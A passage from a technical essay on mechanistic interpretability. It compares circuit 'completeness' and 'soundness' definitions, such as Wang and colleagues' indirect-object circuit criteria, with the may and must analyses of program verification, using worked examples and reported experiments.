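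Must summaries can likewise shorten a proof. In another example, foo calls bar and then takes one of two branches, depending on whether bar's result is above 10. The goal is to prove that foo never returns a negative number. Earlier tests of bar produced results above 20 and results below 5, so both branches are reachable. SMASH therefore proves that neither branch can return a negative number, without first trying to prove that one of them is impossible.

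In the 16 drivers, 32% of the summaries used in an average proof were must summaries, and 36% of those used to find an average bug were not-may summaries. SMASH builds proofs from not-may facts and bug reports from actual runs, and it uses summaries of the other kind only to rule out attempts that cannot succeed.

The proofs also depend on assumptions. SMASH analyses each driver with a model of the operating system and ignores offsets added to pointers, so a "never" in its output applies to a simplified version of the driver's code and surroundings.

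### A network with three hidden units

Both analyses can be done by hand on a small network. Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let

h1 = ReLU(x1)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.9)

h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3)

y = h1 + 10·h2 + 5·h3

Which units can affect y? A unit affects y on an input if setting the unit to zero would change y there.

A may analysis can start from the wiring. A unit with no path of nonzero weights to y could never affect it, but all three units have such a path, so the may set is {h1, h2, h3}. This is essentially a static slice. Interval arithmetic gives a tighter answer:

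x1 lies in [0, 1], so h1 lies in [0, 1]

x2 − 0.9 lies in [−0.9, 0.1], so h2 lies in [0, 0.1]

x1 + x2 − 3 lies in [−3, −1], so h3 is always 0

The may set shrinks to {h1, h2}. The claim that h3 never affects y covers infinitely many inputs, but only within this domain. If both inputs were 2, h3 would be 1. Forcing h3 to 1 in an experiment would raise y by 5, although no input in the domain sets h3 to 1.

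A must analysis starts from runs. On the input (0.5, 0.5), h1 is 0.5, the other two units are 0, and y is 0.5. Runs with x2 below 0.9 all look similar, so they only give the must set {h1}. On the input (0, 1), h1 is 0, h2 is 0.1, and y is 1. All of y comes from h2 here, so this input is a witness for h2, and the must set grows to {h1, h2}. The must set now equals the may set, so h1 and h2 can affect y and h3 cannot.

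Before the witness was found, h2 was in the may set but not the must set, so its status was unknown. The earlier runs could not distinguish h2 from h3, since both were 0 every time. The bounds distinguish them and also indicate where to look for a witness, because h2 reaches its upper limit of 0.1 when x2 is 1.

Suppose a researcher proposes h1 alone as the circuit and sets the other units to zero. The circuit then outputs x1, and its error is 10·h2.

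- The circuit is exact on 90% of inputs, those with x2 at or below 0.9.
- The mean error is 10 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.05.
- The worst error is 1, when x2 = 1.

The network's average output is 0.55 and the circuit's is 0.5, so the circuit scores 91% on a ratio of averages. The claim "h1 alone computes y" is true of every input if the domain stops at x2 = 0.9, but it is false on the full domain, where the input (0, 1) is a counterexample.

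Mean ablation gives a higher score but a worse match. The average value of h2 is 0.005, and freezing it there adds a constant 0.05 to the circuit's output. This makes the circuit's average output equal to the full network's, for a score of 100%. But the circuit matches the network exactly only when x2 is 0.905, and the average size of its error rises from 0.05 to about 0.09.

A researcher who only samples inputs at random may never learn about h2. Each sample misses it with probability 0.9, so n independent samples all miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is just below 1% for n = 44. If all 44 missed, the researcher could reasonably conclude that h2 is active on fewer than 10% of inputs, which is a distributional claim. No finite number of random samples would establish that h2 is never active.

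Sampling helps less as the trigger gets rarer. Suppose h2 is ReLU(x2 − 0.999999), which is active on one input in a million, and its weight in y is 1,000,000, so h2 can still add as much as 1 to y.

| | Active on 1 input in 10 | Active on 1 input in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which h1 alone is exact | 90% | 99.9999% |
| Mean error of h1 alone | 0.05 | 0.0000005 |
| Worst error of h1 alone | 1 | 1 |
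| Chance that 44 samples all miss h2 | 0.97% | 99.996% |
| Samples needed to bring that chance under 1% | 44 | about 4.6 million |
| Interval bound on what h2 adds to y | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The interval calculation is no harder than before, and (0, 1) is still a witness. But this network is tiny, and its bounds are exact. Interval bounds are often far too wide in a large network, so the may set would contain many units that are never active, as well as the few that are active very rarely. Telling them apart requires a tighter bound or an input that activates the unit, and random sampling is unlikely to find such an input.

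## What interpretability papers already mean by complete and sound

Interpretability papers often call a circuit or an explanation complete, and sometimes call it sound. Few use these words as a program analyst would, and some of their definitions conflict. Definitions for circuits usually start from the criteria that Wang and colleagues wrote for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

### The indirect-object circuit

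The circuit's 26 attention heads find the names in a sentence ("Mary", "John" and "John" again in the earlier example), discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues sort them into seven classes:

- Three duplicate token heads detect, at the second "John", that this name has occurred before. Four induction heads do the same job by another route, with help from two previous token heads.
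- Four S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John".
- Three name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads push against the right answer, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes.
- Eight backup name mover heads normally contribute little but take over when the name movers are missing.

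When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads they had not expected compensated for the loss. A circuit without the backups could match the intact model yet fail to show this compensation, so Wang and colleagues decided that faithfulness was not a sufficient test of a circuit.

### Three criteria

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C computes normally, and let F(M) be the average for the full model. C \ K means C with the components in K knocked out. The criteria are:

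faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: for every K ⊆ C, |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small

minimality: for every component v in C, there is some K ⊆ C \ {v} such that |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large

A complete circuit must still match the model after any set of the circuit's components is removed from both. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C1 and C2, and gets the answer right if either one works. C1 alone is faithful. But it is incomplete, because removing all of C1 leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, while the model still answers correctly through C2. The union of C1 and C2 is complete. It is also minimal, because each component of C1 becomes essential once C2 is removed, and vice versa.

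The definition of completeness sets a condition for every subset of the circuit's components. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, and for each one the definition compares two averages over sentences. It doesn't require agreement on individual inputs. For example, in the small network whose unit h2 is active on one input in a million, suppose the proposed circuit is h1 alone. Let F be the average output under zero ablation. The circuit has two subsets, the empty set and {h1}, and for both the averages almost coincide. The circuit is complete by this definition even though the output sometimes depends on h2.

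The average also covers only sentences generated from the researchers' templates. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They devised this attack from their understanding of the circuit, but they note that their analysis doesn't explain some of the heads' behaviour on these sentences.

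### How the circuit did

Testing all 67 million subsets was impractical, so Wang and colleagues searched for subsets with large mismatches in three ways. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave only small mismatches. A greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, reached 3.09, close to the full model's average logit difference of 3.56. One of the sets it found has only four heads: a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads.

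Completeness is a claim about every subset, so one such set is enough to show that the circuit is not complete by the paper's own definition. The paper acknowledges that the circuit fails the hardest tests. The sets mix heads from several classes, so the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was more faithful on average, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Tests on random subsets and whole classes showed that it was less complete than the larger circuit, but the greedy search found similarly large mismatches in both.

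Minimality is easier to confirm, since it takes only one suitable K per head. Wang and colleagues found one for each of the 26 heads. The effects range from about 1% of the model's logit difference, for two of the backup heads, to 37%, for a duplicate token head.

### Counterexamples

Niels uit de Bos and Iván Arcuschin, in a post on the forum LessWrong, show that the formulas can fail to match the plain-language ideas behind them. In their main example, node A does a task perfectly. Two other nodes always output −1 and +1, and the network adds all three outputs, so the constants cancel. Removing just one constant node by zero ablation shifts the sum by 1, and the score drops from 1 to 0.

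- The circuit {A, −1} scores 0, so it is incomplete. Removing the −1 node leaves {A}, which scores 1 and is complete. An incomplete circuit has become complete by losing a component.
- The whole network, {A, −1, +1}, is faithful, complete and minimal, because removing any single node ruins it. But it contains {A}, which is also faithful, complete and minimal.

The first result holds because K can be the empty set, which reduces the completeness condition to faithfulness. A circuit that is unfaithful for any reason, including a harmful extra part, therefore counts as incomplete. The second result holds because the minimality test removes nodes one at a time, never the two constants together. If a researcher draws the constants as a single node, the whole network is no longer minimal, so minimality depends on how finely the graph is drawn.

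Both results depend on zero ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which would leave a constant node unchanged. The example can be adapted to mean ablation by having the two nodes output opposite numbers that vary widely between inputs. Mean-ablating one of them then leaves the other uncancelled, and accuracy falls.

Hadad and colleagues distinguish several grades of minimality. A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single component breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no valid circuit is smaller. The three-node network is locally but not cardinally minimal. Wang and colleagues' criterion is weaker still because a head can count as necessary once others have been removed, as *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) points out.

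Stronger forms can be checked on very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trained language models further so that a behaviour ran through fewer connections. A circuit with 13 edges has only 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all, though the test still averages accuracy over prompts. Of 19 small circuits, 11 contained no smaller subset that still did the task accurately enough, and the other eight had unnecessary edges.

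A complete circuit has to include every backup head, even those that do nothing until an experimenter disables something else. Uit de Bos and Arcuschin regard this as a design decision with arguments on both sides. Including them makes sense if the goal is to predict what ablations will do, but less sense if the goal is to explain what the model does on ordinary runs.

### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replace the search over subsets with three statistical tests:

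- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** after the circuit is knocked out, the remaining network's score on an input should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit, which is presumably useless. The threshold was the 90th percentile of such useless edges.

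Two transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The four circuits that researchers had found in trained models did worse: the indirect-object circuit and the circuits for repeating an earlier sequence (induction), choosing a later year (greater-than) and naming the next argument in Python documentation (docstring).

| | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
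|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the circuit outscores the model | 3% | 24% | 7% | 10% |
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Conflicting results |

In the paper's main results, the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter significantly. About 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit and 50% of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

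Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real discrepancies, and the induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of just 40 text sequences.

They also ran two easier tests that compared a circuit with random ones. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out any of the four circuits did more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. Both results are distributional claims over random inputs and random circuits.

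### Completeness as damage

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, considered random subsets too unreliable for measuring completeness, so they adopted a simpler definition: a circuit is complete if the model performs badly at the task without it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the same definition in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They report that, for circuits from one search method, the older score was 1.1 ± 1.6 when computed from five random subsets, while the new score was 1.3 ± 0.13. The two scores measure different things, so only their spreads are comparable.

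The newer definition, the removal test, is the case of the older one where K is the whole circuit. In that case, the condition of Wang and colleagues compares the model without the circuit to an empty circuit, which can't do the task. A circuit that meets their condition for every K therefore also passes the removal test, but a circuit can pass the removal test without meeting their condition. Suppose a model needs both A1 and A2 to do the task, as in a logical AND. The model fails without A1, so {A1} is complete by the removal test. But {A1} is incomplete by the older definition, because A1 can't do the task alone.

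Chen, Zhu and colleagues analyze faithfulness and completeness for three kinds of connection. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes separately. The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that is complete in the removal sense includes all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate.

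Most search methods start from a normal run and corrupt edges to see which ones matter. They tend to miss edges into OR gates, because either input is enough on its own. Chen, Zhu and colleagues therefore also start from a corrupted run and restore edges, which reveals the OR gates. They call the combined result a "logically sound circuit", meaning that it includes the edges of all three kinds of gate. The term doesn't imply a proof that covers every input, and they acknowledge that other gates, such as exclusive OR, may exist. In GPT-2 small, removing these circuits did more damage on three tasks than removing equally large circuits found by the standard searches.

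Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the indirect-object circuit with resample ablation did more damage than knocking out the entire model. They concluded that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

Recent work on circuits also uses "completeness" in other ways. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), it measures the performance that remains after the circuit is removed, so a perfect score is 0, whereas for Chen, Zhu and colleagues higher is better. The "completeness test" in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) replaces everything outside the explanation, which tests what Wang and colleagues call faithfulness. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* adds "completeness under selection", meaning that the chosen heads still perform their function on prompts that were not used to choose them. This sense does concern inputs, but it covers only a sample of them.

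### Explanations of individual predictions

Explainable AI is a broader field that also covers explanations for ordinary users. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) defines soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". An explanation is less sound if it describes a simpler model than the real one, and less complete if it leaves out part of the system. In the study, 17 people in four groups received song recommendations with explanations that varied in soundness and completeness. The group with the most complete and sound explanations had three of the four best scores for understanding the system. The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, though the sample was small.

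These definitions come from logic, but they nearly reverse the usage in static analysis. Let S be everything true of how the system works, and R everything stated in the explanation. For Kulesza and colleagues, an explanation is sound if R ⊆ S and complete if S ⊆ R, which is the condition for a static analyser to be sound.

Attribution methods divide credit for a prediction among the input features, such as pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x and adds up each feature's effect along the way. It satisfies an axiom they call completeness, where aᵢ is the credit given to feature i:

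a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

This is an accounting identity. It guarantees that the credits add up to the change in output, but it doesn't determine how they are divided among the features. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, while Shapley-Shubik gives each feature half. Both are complete because the credits add up to 1. The completeness score of attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt, is also a kind of accounting.

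A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its label. The usual test keeps the marked pixels, greys out the rest and checks that the label survives. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, treat the map as a proof that the network assigns label a to image x. A good method should be able to prove the network's own label and no others. Let f be the network's probability for the label on the full image, and g its average probability on masked versions that keep varying numbers of pixels. For α and β up to 1:

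α-complete: g ≥ α·f

β-sound: g ≤ f/β

The standard test checks only the first condition. Gupta and colleagues found an image of a bird that the network gave at most a 0.00001 probability of being a frog. A mask made to support "frog" raised the average probability to about 0.71, because the shape of a mask can influence the network. Their overall scores take the worst label for each image and then average over images, so a good score still allows some failures.

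Formal explainable AI comes closer to program analysis. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), a sufficient explanation is a set of input features whose values determine the predicted class, whatever values the other features take within a stated range. A verifier can prove this for all those values at once. *FAME* (2026) applies "sound" and "complete" to the verifier, much as other work on neural network verification does. These explanations concern input features, but the condition that Hadad and colleagues set for circuits is also a "for all" claim.

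### The senses compared

| Who uses the word | What it quantifies over | Nearest program-analysis notion |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: complete circuit | Every subset of the circuit's components, with scores averaged over sentences | None for the formula; the aim of including every component used resembles a static analyser's soundness |
| Yu and colleagues; Chen, Zhu and colleagues; *Sparse Transformer*: complete circuit | One removal, of the whole circuit, on the prompts tested | None |
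| *From Approximation to Emergence*: completeness test | Replacement values drawn from a baseline distribution | None; this is faithfulness |
| *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*: completeness under selection | A sample of prompts not used to choose the heads | None; this is testing on new data |
| Chen, Zhu and colleagues: logically sound circuit | Edges of AND, OR and ADDER gates | None |
| Kulesza and colleagues: sound explanation | Every statement in the explanation | Soundness of a bug finder that raises no false alarms |
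| Kulesza and colleagues: complete explanation | Every part of the system | Soundness of a static analyser |
| Sundararajan and colleagues: complete attribution | All features of one input, relative to one baseline | None |
| Gupta and colleagues: complete and sound saliency method | Every label, averaged over images | Soundness and completeness in logic, as matters of degree |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow*: sound explanation | Every value of the omitted features within a range around one input | Soundness of a program verifier |
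| *FAME*: sound and complete verifier | Every explanation submitted to the verifier | Soundness and completeness of a neural network verifier |

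## Whether a circuit over-approximates or under-approximates its network

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers offer as an account of the whole. It could over-approximate the network, as a static analyser does a program, or under-approximate it, as a bug finder does. Existing definitions of a complete or sound circuit don't settle which. The answer depends on whether the circuit is used to draw conclusions about the network's outputs or about its components.

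### A circuit returns one output

Over-approximation and under-approximation are relations between sets. An analyser produces a set of possible results, whereas a circuit computes a single output C(x) for each input x once the experimenter has fixed the replacement values for the ablated components. The network also computes a single output, M(x), for each input. One of the sets {C(x)} and {M(x)} can therefore contain the other only if C(x) = M(x).

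So if C(x) and M(x) differ, the circuit is wrong about x. The interval [−1, 1] is an imprecise description of x − x, but it includes the true value, 0. A circuit that predicts "John" where the model predicts "Mary" gives a different answer, rather than a broader or narrower one.

Comparing the set of outputs a circuit produces over all prompts with the model's set is uninformative. For example, a circuit that answered each prompt in a list with the right name for the next prompt would produce almost exactly the model's set of names while getting nearly every prompt wrong.

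Attaching a tolerance to the circuit works better. Let R(x) be all the outputs within distance δ of the circuit's output C(x). A proof that R(x) contains the network's output M(x) for every x in the domain shows that the circuit and its tolerance together over-approximate the network's behaviour, as an interval would. Hadad and colleagues set this "for every z in Z" condition for circuits. A faithfulness score cannot supply δ, because the score is an average and δ must cover the worst error. In the network with three hidden units, the circuit's mean error was 0.05 but its worst error was 1, so δ would have to be at least 1.

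### Included and omitted components

A circuit is also a set of components, and here the comparison with program analysis works better. Say that a component matters on an input if ablating it there changes the output by more than δ, and let S be the set of components that matter on at least one input in the domain. Anyone who presents C as the circuit for a task suggests two things:

inclusion: every component in C matters on some input, so C ⊆ S

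omission: every component outside C matters on no input, so S ⊆ C

The inclusion claim is existential and makes C an under-approximation of S, while the omission claim is universal and makes C an over-approximation of S. Together they amount to exactness, C = S. Papers seldom state the omission claim, but it is hard to read a circuit diagram without assuming it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, for instance, introduce completeness as the question of whether a circuit includes all the important paths that affect the output.

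Experiments on a sample of inputs can prove the claim about an included component but not the claim about an omitted one. A single input on which ablating a component changes the output by more than δ proves the inclusion claim. A mean change larger than δ also proves it, because the change must then exceed δ on at least one input. For an omitted component, finding no change on a million inputs doesn't prove that the next input will show none, and a small mean can hide a large effect on a rare input.

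A single input on which an omitted component matters refutes the claim that it can be omitted, but no sample of inputs can refute an inclusion claim. Shi and colleagues found that half the edges in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. This eliminates the evidence for including those edges, but any of them might still matter on an untested prompt.

A well-tested circuit is therefore a must set plus a conjecture that nothing else matters. Even if many attempts to refute the conjecture have failed, sampling cannot turn it into a may claim.

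When a circuit omits several components, a researcher can ablate them separately or all at once, and the results can differ. Ablating redundant components may do damage only when they are all ablated together, while ablating components that cancel each other may do damage only when they are ablated separately. Faithfulness tests ablate everything outside the circuit together, so they test only whether those components can all be omitted at once. They do not show that any particular omitted component is irrelevant.

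Redundancy appears to be common in trained models. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, but they drew the tokens from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and repeated each search three times. The circuits had different edges, even when only the run differed. However, edges that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper attributes the differences between circuits to information having several possible routes. A search that prunes edges has to keep one route, and small differences determine which, so an edge that one run omits may appear in the next.

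Which edges a circuit omits also depends on how faithful it has to be. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) plots faithfulness against circuit size for the indirect-object task. For the standard model in that comparison, the curve flattens after 85–90% faithfulness, and closing the remaining gap takes a much larger circuit. Many edges outside an 85% circuit therefore contribute something, and their omission shows only that the circuit could reach 85% without them.

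### The graph of everything that may matter

The network's true may graph has an edge wherever one component's output reaches another through nonzero weights. Building it requires no experiments. Like a static slice, it is sound. Its omission claims hold on every input because a component with no path to the output cannot affect the output.

In an ordinary transformer, the may graph is nearly useless. Because all components share the residual stream, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso draw an edge from each node to every node downstream of it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports that this gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. That is every edge the order of computation allows, if we include the embedding and the final output and count each attention head's query, key and value as separate inputs. The graph rules out only edges that run backward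 and edges between heads in the same layer.

Circuits are far smaller. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several for the indirect-object task, including one with 402 edges found by automated search. Taken at face value, this circuit implies about 32,000 omission claims, and the may graph supports none of them.

Looking inside the components does not help much. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and output scores. There are about 331 million of these connections, called virtual weights, and some large ones do no useful work. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in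 the training text. Turner and colleagues attribute such connections to interference, since the model has to pass many connections through a stream of only 256 numbers.

A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters. Turner and colleagues instead estimated each weight's effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss, the standard measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01 on held-out text. This is a distributional claim, so it would not justify deleting those weights from a may graph. The removal also leaves a lot to explain, because they estimate that tens of millions of the weights help the model on average.

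Numerical bounds could justify deletions in a transformer, as interval arithmetic did for h3 in the network with three hidden units. An attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors, so it cannot be longer than the longest of them, and an analyst could carry such limits forward to bound the head's effect on the logits. If ablating a component cannot move any logit by as much as half the gap between the top two, the model's first choice stays the same. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) applies a similar test to inputs instead of components. It computes a worst-case bound on how far the output can move over a class of inputs, and a small enough bound proves that the predicted token is the same for the whole class.

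Small bounds on individual edges can add up to a large bound on their combined effect. Suppose an analyst proved that ablating any one edge, whatever else was already ablated, moves the logit difference by at most 0.001. Each of the 32,000 edges outside the 402-edge circuit would be negligible on its own. Together they could still move the logit difference by 32, far more than its average of 3.56 in the indirect-object task. The true combined effect is probably much smaller, since many of the changes would cancel, but a worst-case bound has to allow for the case where they don't. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports a version of this problem even in one-layer models without MLPs, and names the compounding of errors that have no structure to exploit as a key obstacle to short proofs.

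### Adding components can break a circuit

An over-approximation stays sound when units are added. If {h1, h2} includes every unit that can affect the output, so does {h1, h2, h3}. Removing units from an under-approximation keeps it valid, because the remaining entries in the must set are still true. But adding or removing units can make a faithful circuit unfaithful.

Hadad and colleagues show this with a network that takes two bits, x1 and x2, and has six components. The network combines the components' outputs by exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal bits cancel.

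v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The full network computes x2, because everything except v1 cancels. Ablated components are set to 0.

| Circuit | What it computes | Where it matches the network |
|---|---|---|
| {v1} | x2 | All four inputs |
| {v1, v2} | x1 ⊕ x2 | Only where x1 = 0 |
| {v1, v2, v3} | x2 | All four inputs |
| {v1, v2, v3, v4} | x1 | Only where x1 = x2 |
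| {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} | x2 | All four inputs |
| {v2, v4} | x2 | All four inputs |

Adding v2 to a perfect circuit ruins it, and adding v3 repairs it. Hadad and colleagues call a standard for circuits monotonic if enlarging a circuit that meets the standard always gives another circuit that meets it:

if C ⊆ C′ and C is faithful, then C′ is faithful

A test that requires a circuit to match the network on every input, with ablated components set to zero, is about as strict as a behavioural test can be, but it is still not monotonic.

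The example also shows that a circuit's omitted components can matter individually even if they don't matter jointly. {v1} matches the network on every input, so its five omitted components don't matter jointly. But zeroing v2 alone in the full network changes the answer whenever x1 is 1, and v3, v4 and v5 each matter on some inputs too, which leaves v6 as the only omitted component that never matters. {v2, v4} is just as faithful as {v1}, although the two circuits share no components.

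A search that removes one component at a time, and stops when every further removal does damage, can keep components that could be removed as a group. Hadad and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with x between 0 and 1. The search returns the whole network because it never tries to remove the two cancelling ReLU units together.

Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where adding the backup and negative heads made Wang and colleagues' circuit less faithful.

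Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity returns under a stricter standard. The circuit must stay within δ of the network for all values that the omitted components take on any input in a chosen set, which must include the test inputs. The proof also requires that values from different inputs can be mixed freely and that some single input produces each mixture. Adding a component to the circuit then replaces its range of allowed values with one value from that range, so the larger circuit can produce only outputs that the smaller one could already produce.

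This standard also supplies the set that an ordinary circuit lacks. For an input x, let R(x) now be all the outputs the circuit gives as the omitted components vary. R(x) contains M(x), because the omitted components' actual values on x are among those allowed. A circuit used this way therefore over-approximates the network's output, and adding components can only make the description more precise.

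The drawback is a bigger circuit. In the six-component network, v2 and v3 are always equal, so some mixtures of values never occur and the theorem does not apply. If an experimenter varied each omitted component freely anyway, any one of v1 to v5 could flip the answer, and a faithful circuit would have to include all five. Only v6 could be left out, because its value is always 0. A may analysis would also give this five-component set, which is much less informative than {v1}.

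### Searching for the worst inputs

If nobody can prove the joint omission claim for a real language model, the next best thing is to try hard to refute it. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this in the study whose indirect-object results illustrated the three readings of a circuit claim. They tested the docstring and greater-than circuits in the same way, measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs and the circuit's on a million pairs of original and altered prompts for each task.

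These mixed pairs are harsher than the original tests, since they can change the object and place as well as the names. A critic could say that the circuit fails because the experimenter injected misleading information, not because the omitted components do anything useful. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that the published explanation of the circuit mentions only names, so if that explanation is right, the object and place should make no difference. They also repeated the test with a million pairs matched in the original way.

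| Circuit | Mean, mixed pairs | Maximum, mixed pairs | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The objection explains much of the average divergence, since the mean for the indirect-object circuit falls almost ninefold with matched pairs. It does not explain the worst cases, because the maximum of 8.83 is about 15 standard deviations above the mean. On one matched pair, the model correctly completes "Jacob gave a necklace to" with "Stephen", while the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. Each such pair shows that something outside the circuit matters, but not which component.

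The failures differ between tasks. In the worst mixed pair for the indirect-object circuit, Sean gives a basketball to Tiffany. The model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit's three most likely continuations are "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the altered sentence. To explain the failures on romantic objects, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active only in romantic contexts, but this does not explain the failure on the basketball. The dataset has only eight objects, so the circuit might do even worse on others.

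For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs share one altered prompt, which has a parameter called "file". The circuit tends to predict "file" even though the word isn't in the original prompt. The greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, held up best. Even in its ten worst pairs, its top prediction matched the model's. Those pairs are also easy to explain, because they combine a late starting year such as 1694, which few two-digit endings can follow, with an altered year such as 1601, which almost any ending can follow.

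The maximum over a sample is a lower bound on the true maximum, but a sample can also give an upper bound on a percentile. Suppose 95% of all pairs have a divergence below some unknown value v. The chance that 59 independent pairs all fall below v is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the largest of 59 measured divergences is at least v with 95% probability. This bound is usually loose, because the largest value may be much larger than v. With more samples, the experimenter can use a value below the maximum instead. With 1,282 pairs in ascending order, the 1,231st value, at the 96% mark, is also at least v with 95% probability.

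uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive the general rule from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance that too many samples fall below the true percentile. In the table, the margin is how far above the target percentile the experimenter reads off the value.

| Percentile to bound | Probability that the bound holds | Margin, in percentage points | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 4 | 59 |
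| 95th | 95% | 1 | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.5 | 1,049 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.05 | 31,236 |

The rule assumes independent samples, but each prompt appears in a thousand of the million mixed pairs, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso conservatively count those pairs as 1,000 samples. With that count, the bound on the 95th percentile holds with about 92% probability. The researchers drew the matched pairs independently, so the figures for those pairs are more reliable.

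A percentile bound does not limit how badly the circuit does on the inputs the bound leaves out. Among the matched indirect-object pairs, 99.99% had a divergence of at most 5.34, but the worst was 8.83.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

Circuits have also done poorly in later tests. In 2026, Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to check circuits that they had found in image networks by sampling. A circuit passed if it stayed within the tolerance throughout small regions around its test images. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tests circuits from an image classifier and GPT-2 small on data that differ from those used to find them.

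Zhang and colleagues looked at the prompts on which the model itself makes a mistake. These prompts barely affect an ordinary average, though the results are still averages over them and not a worst-case test. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts, so a circuit that reproduced every correct answer and none of the errors would agree with the model more than 99% of the time.

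The circuits they tested come close to that description. With mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit and three found by automated search agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it gets wrong. The test allows just two answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's error gives the correct name. The omitted components must therefore contribute to the model's mistakes.

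Circuits may reproduce errors less well because the model's preference is often weak when it errs, so a small discrepancy can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing correct and incorrect prompts on which the model's preference was equally strong. The gap between correct answers and errors shrank in several tests on multiple-choice science questions, but it persisted in every indirect-object test. Not every circuit shows this gap. One automated circuit for the docstring task reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, though it was not very faithful on either.

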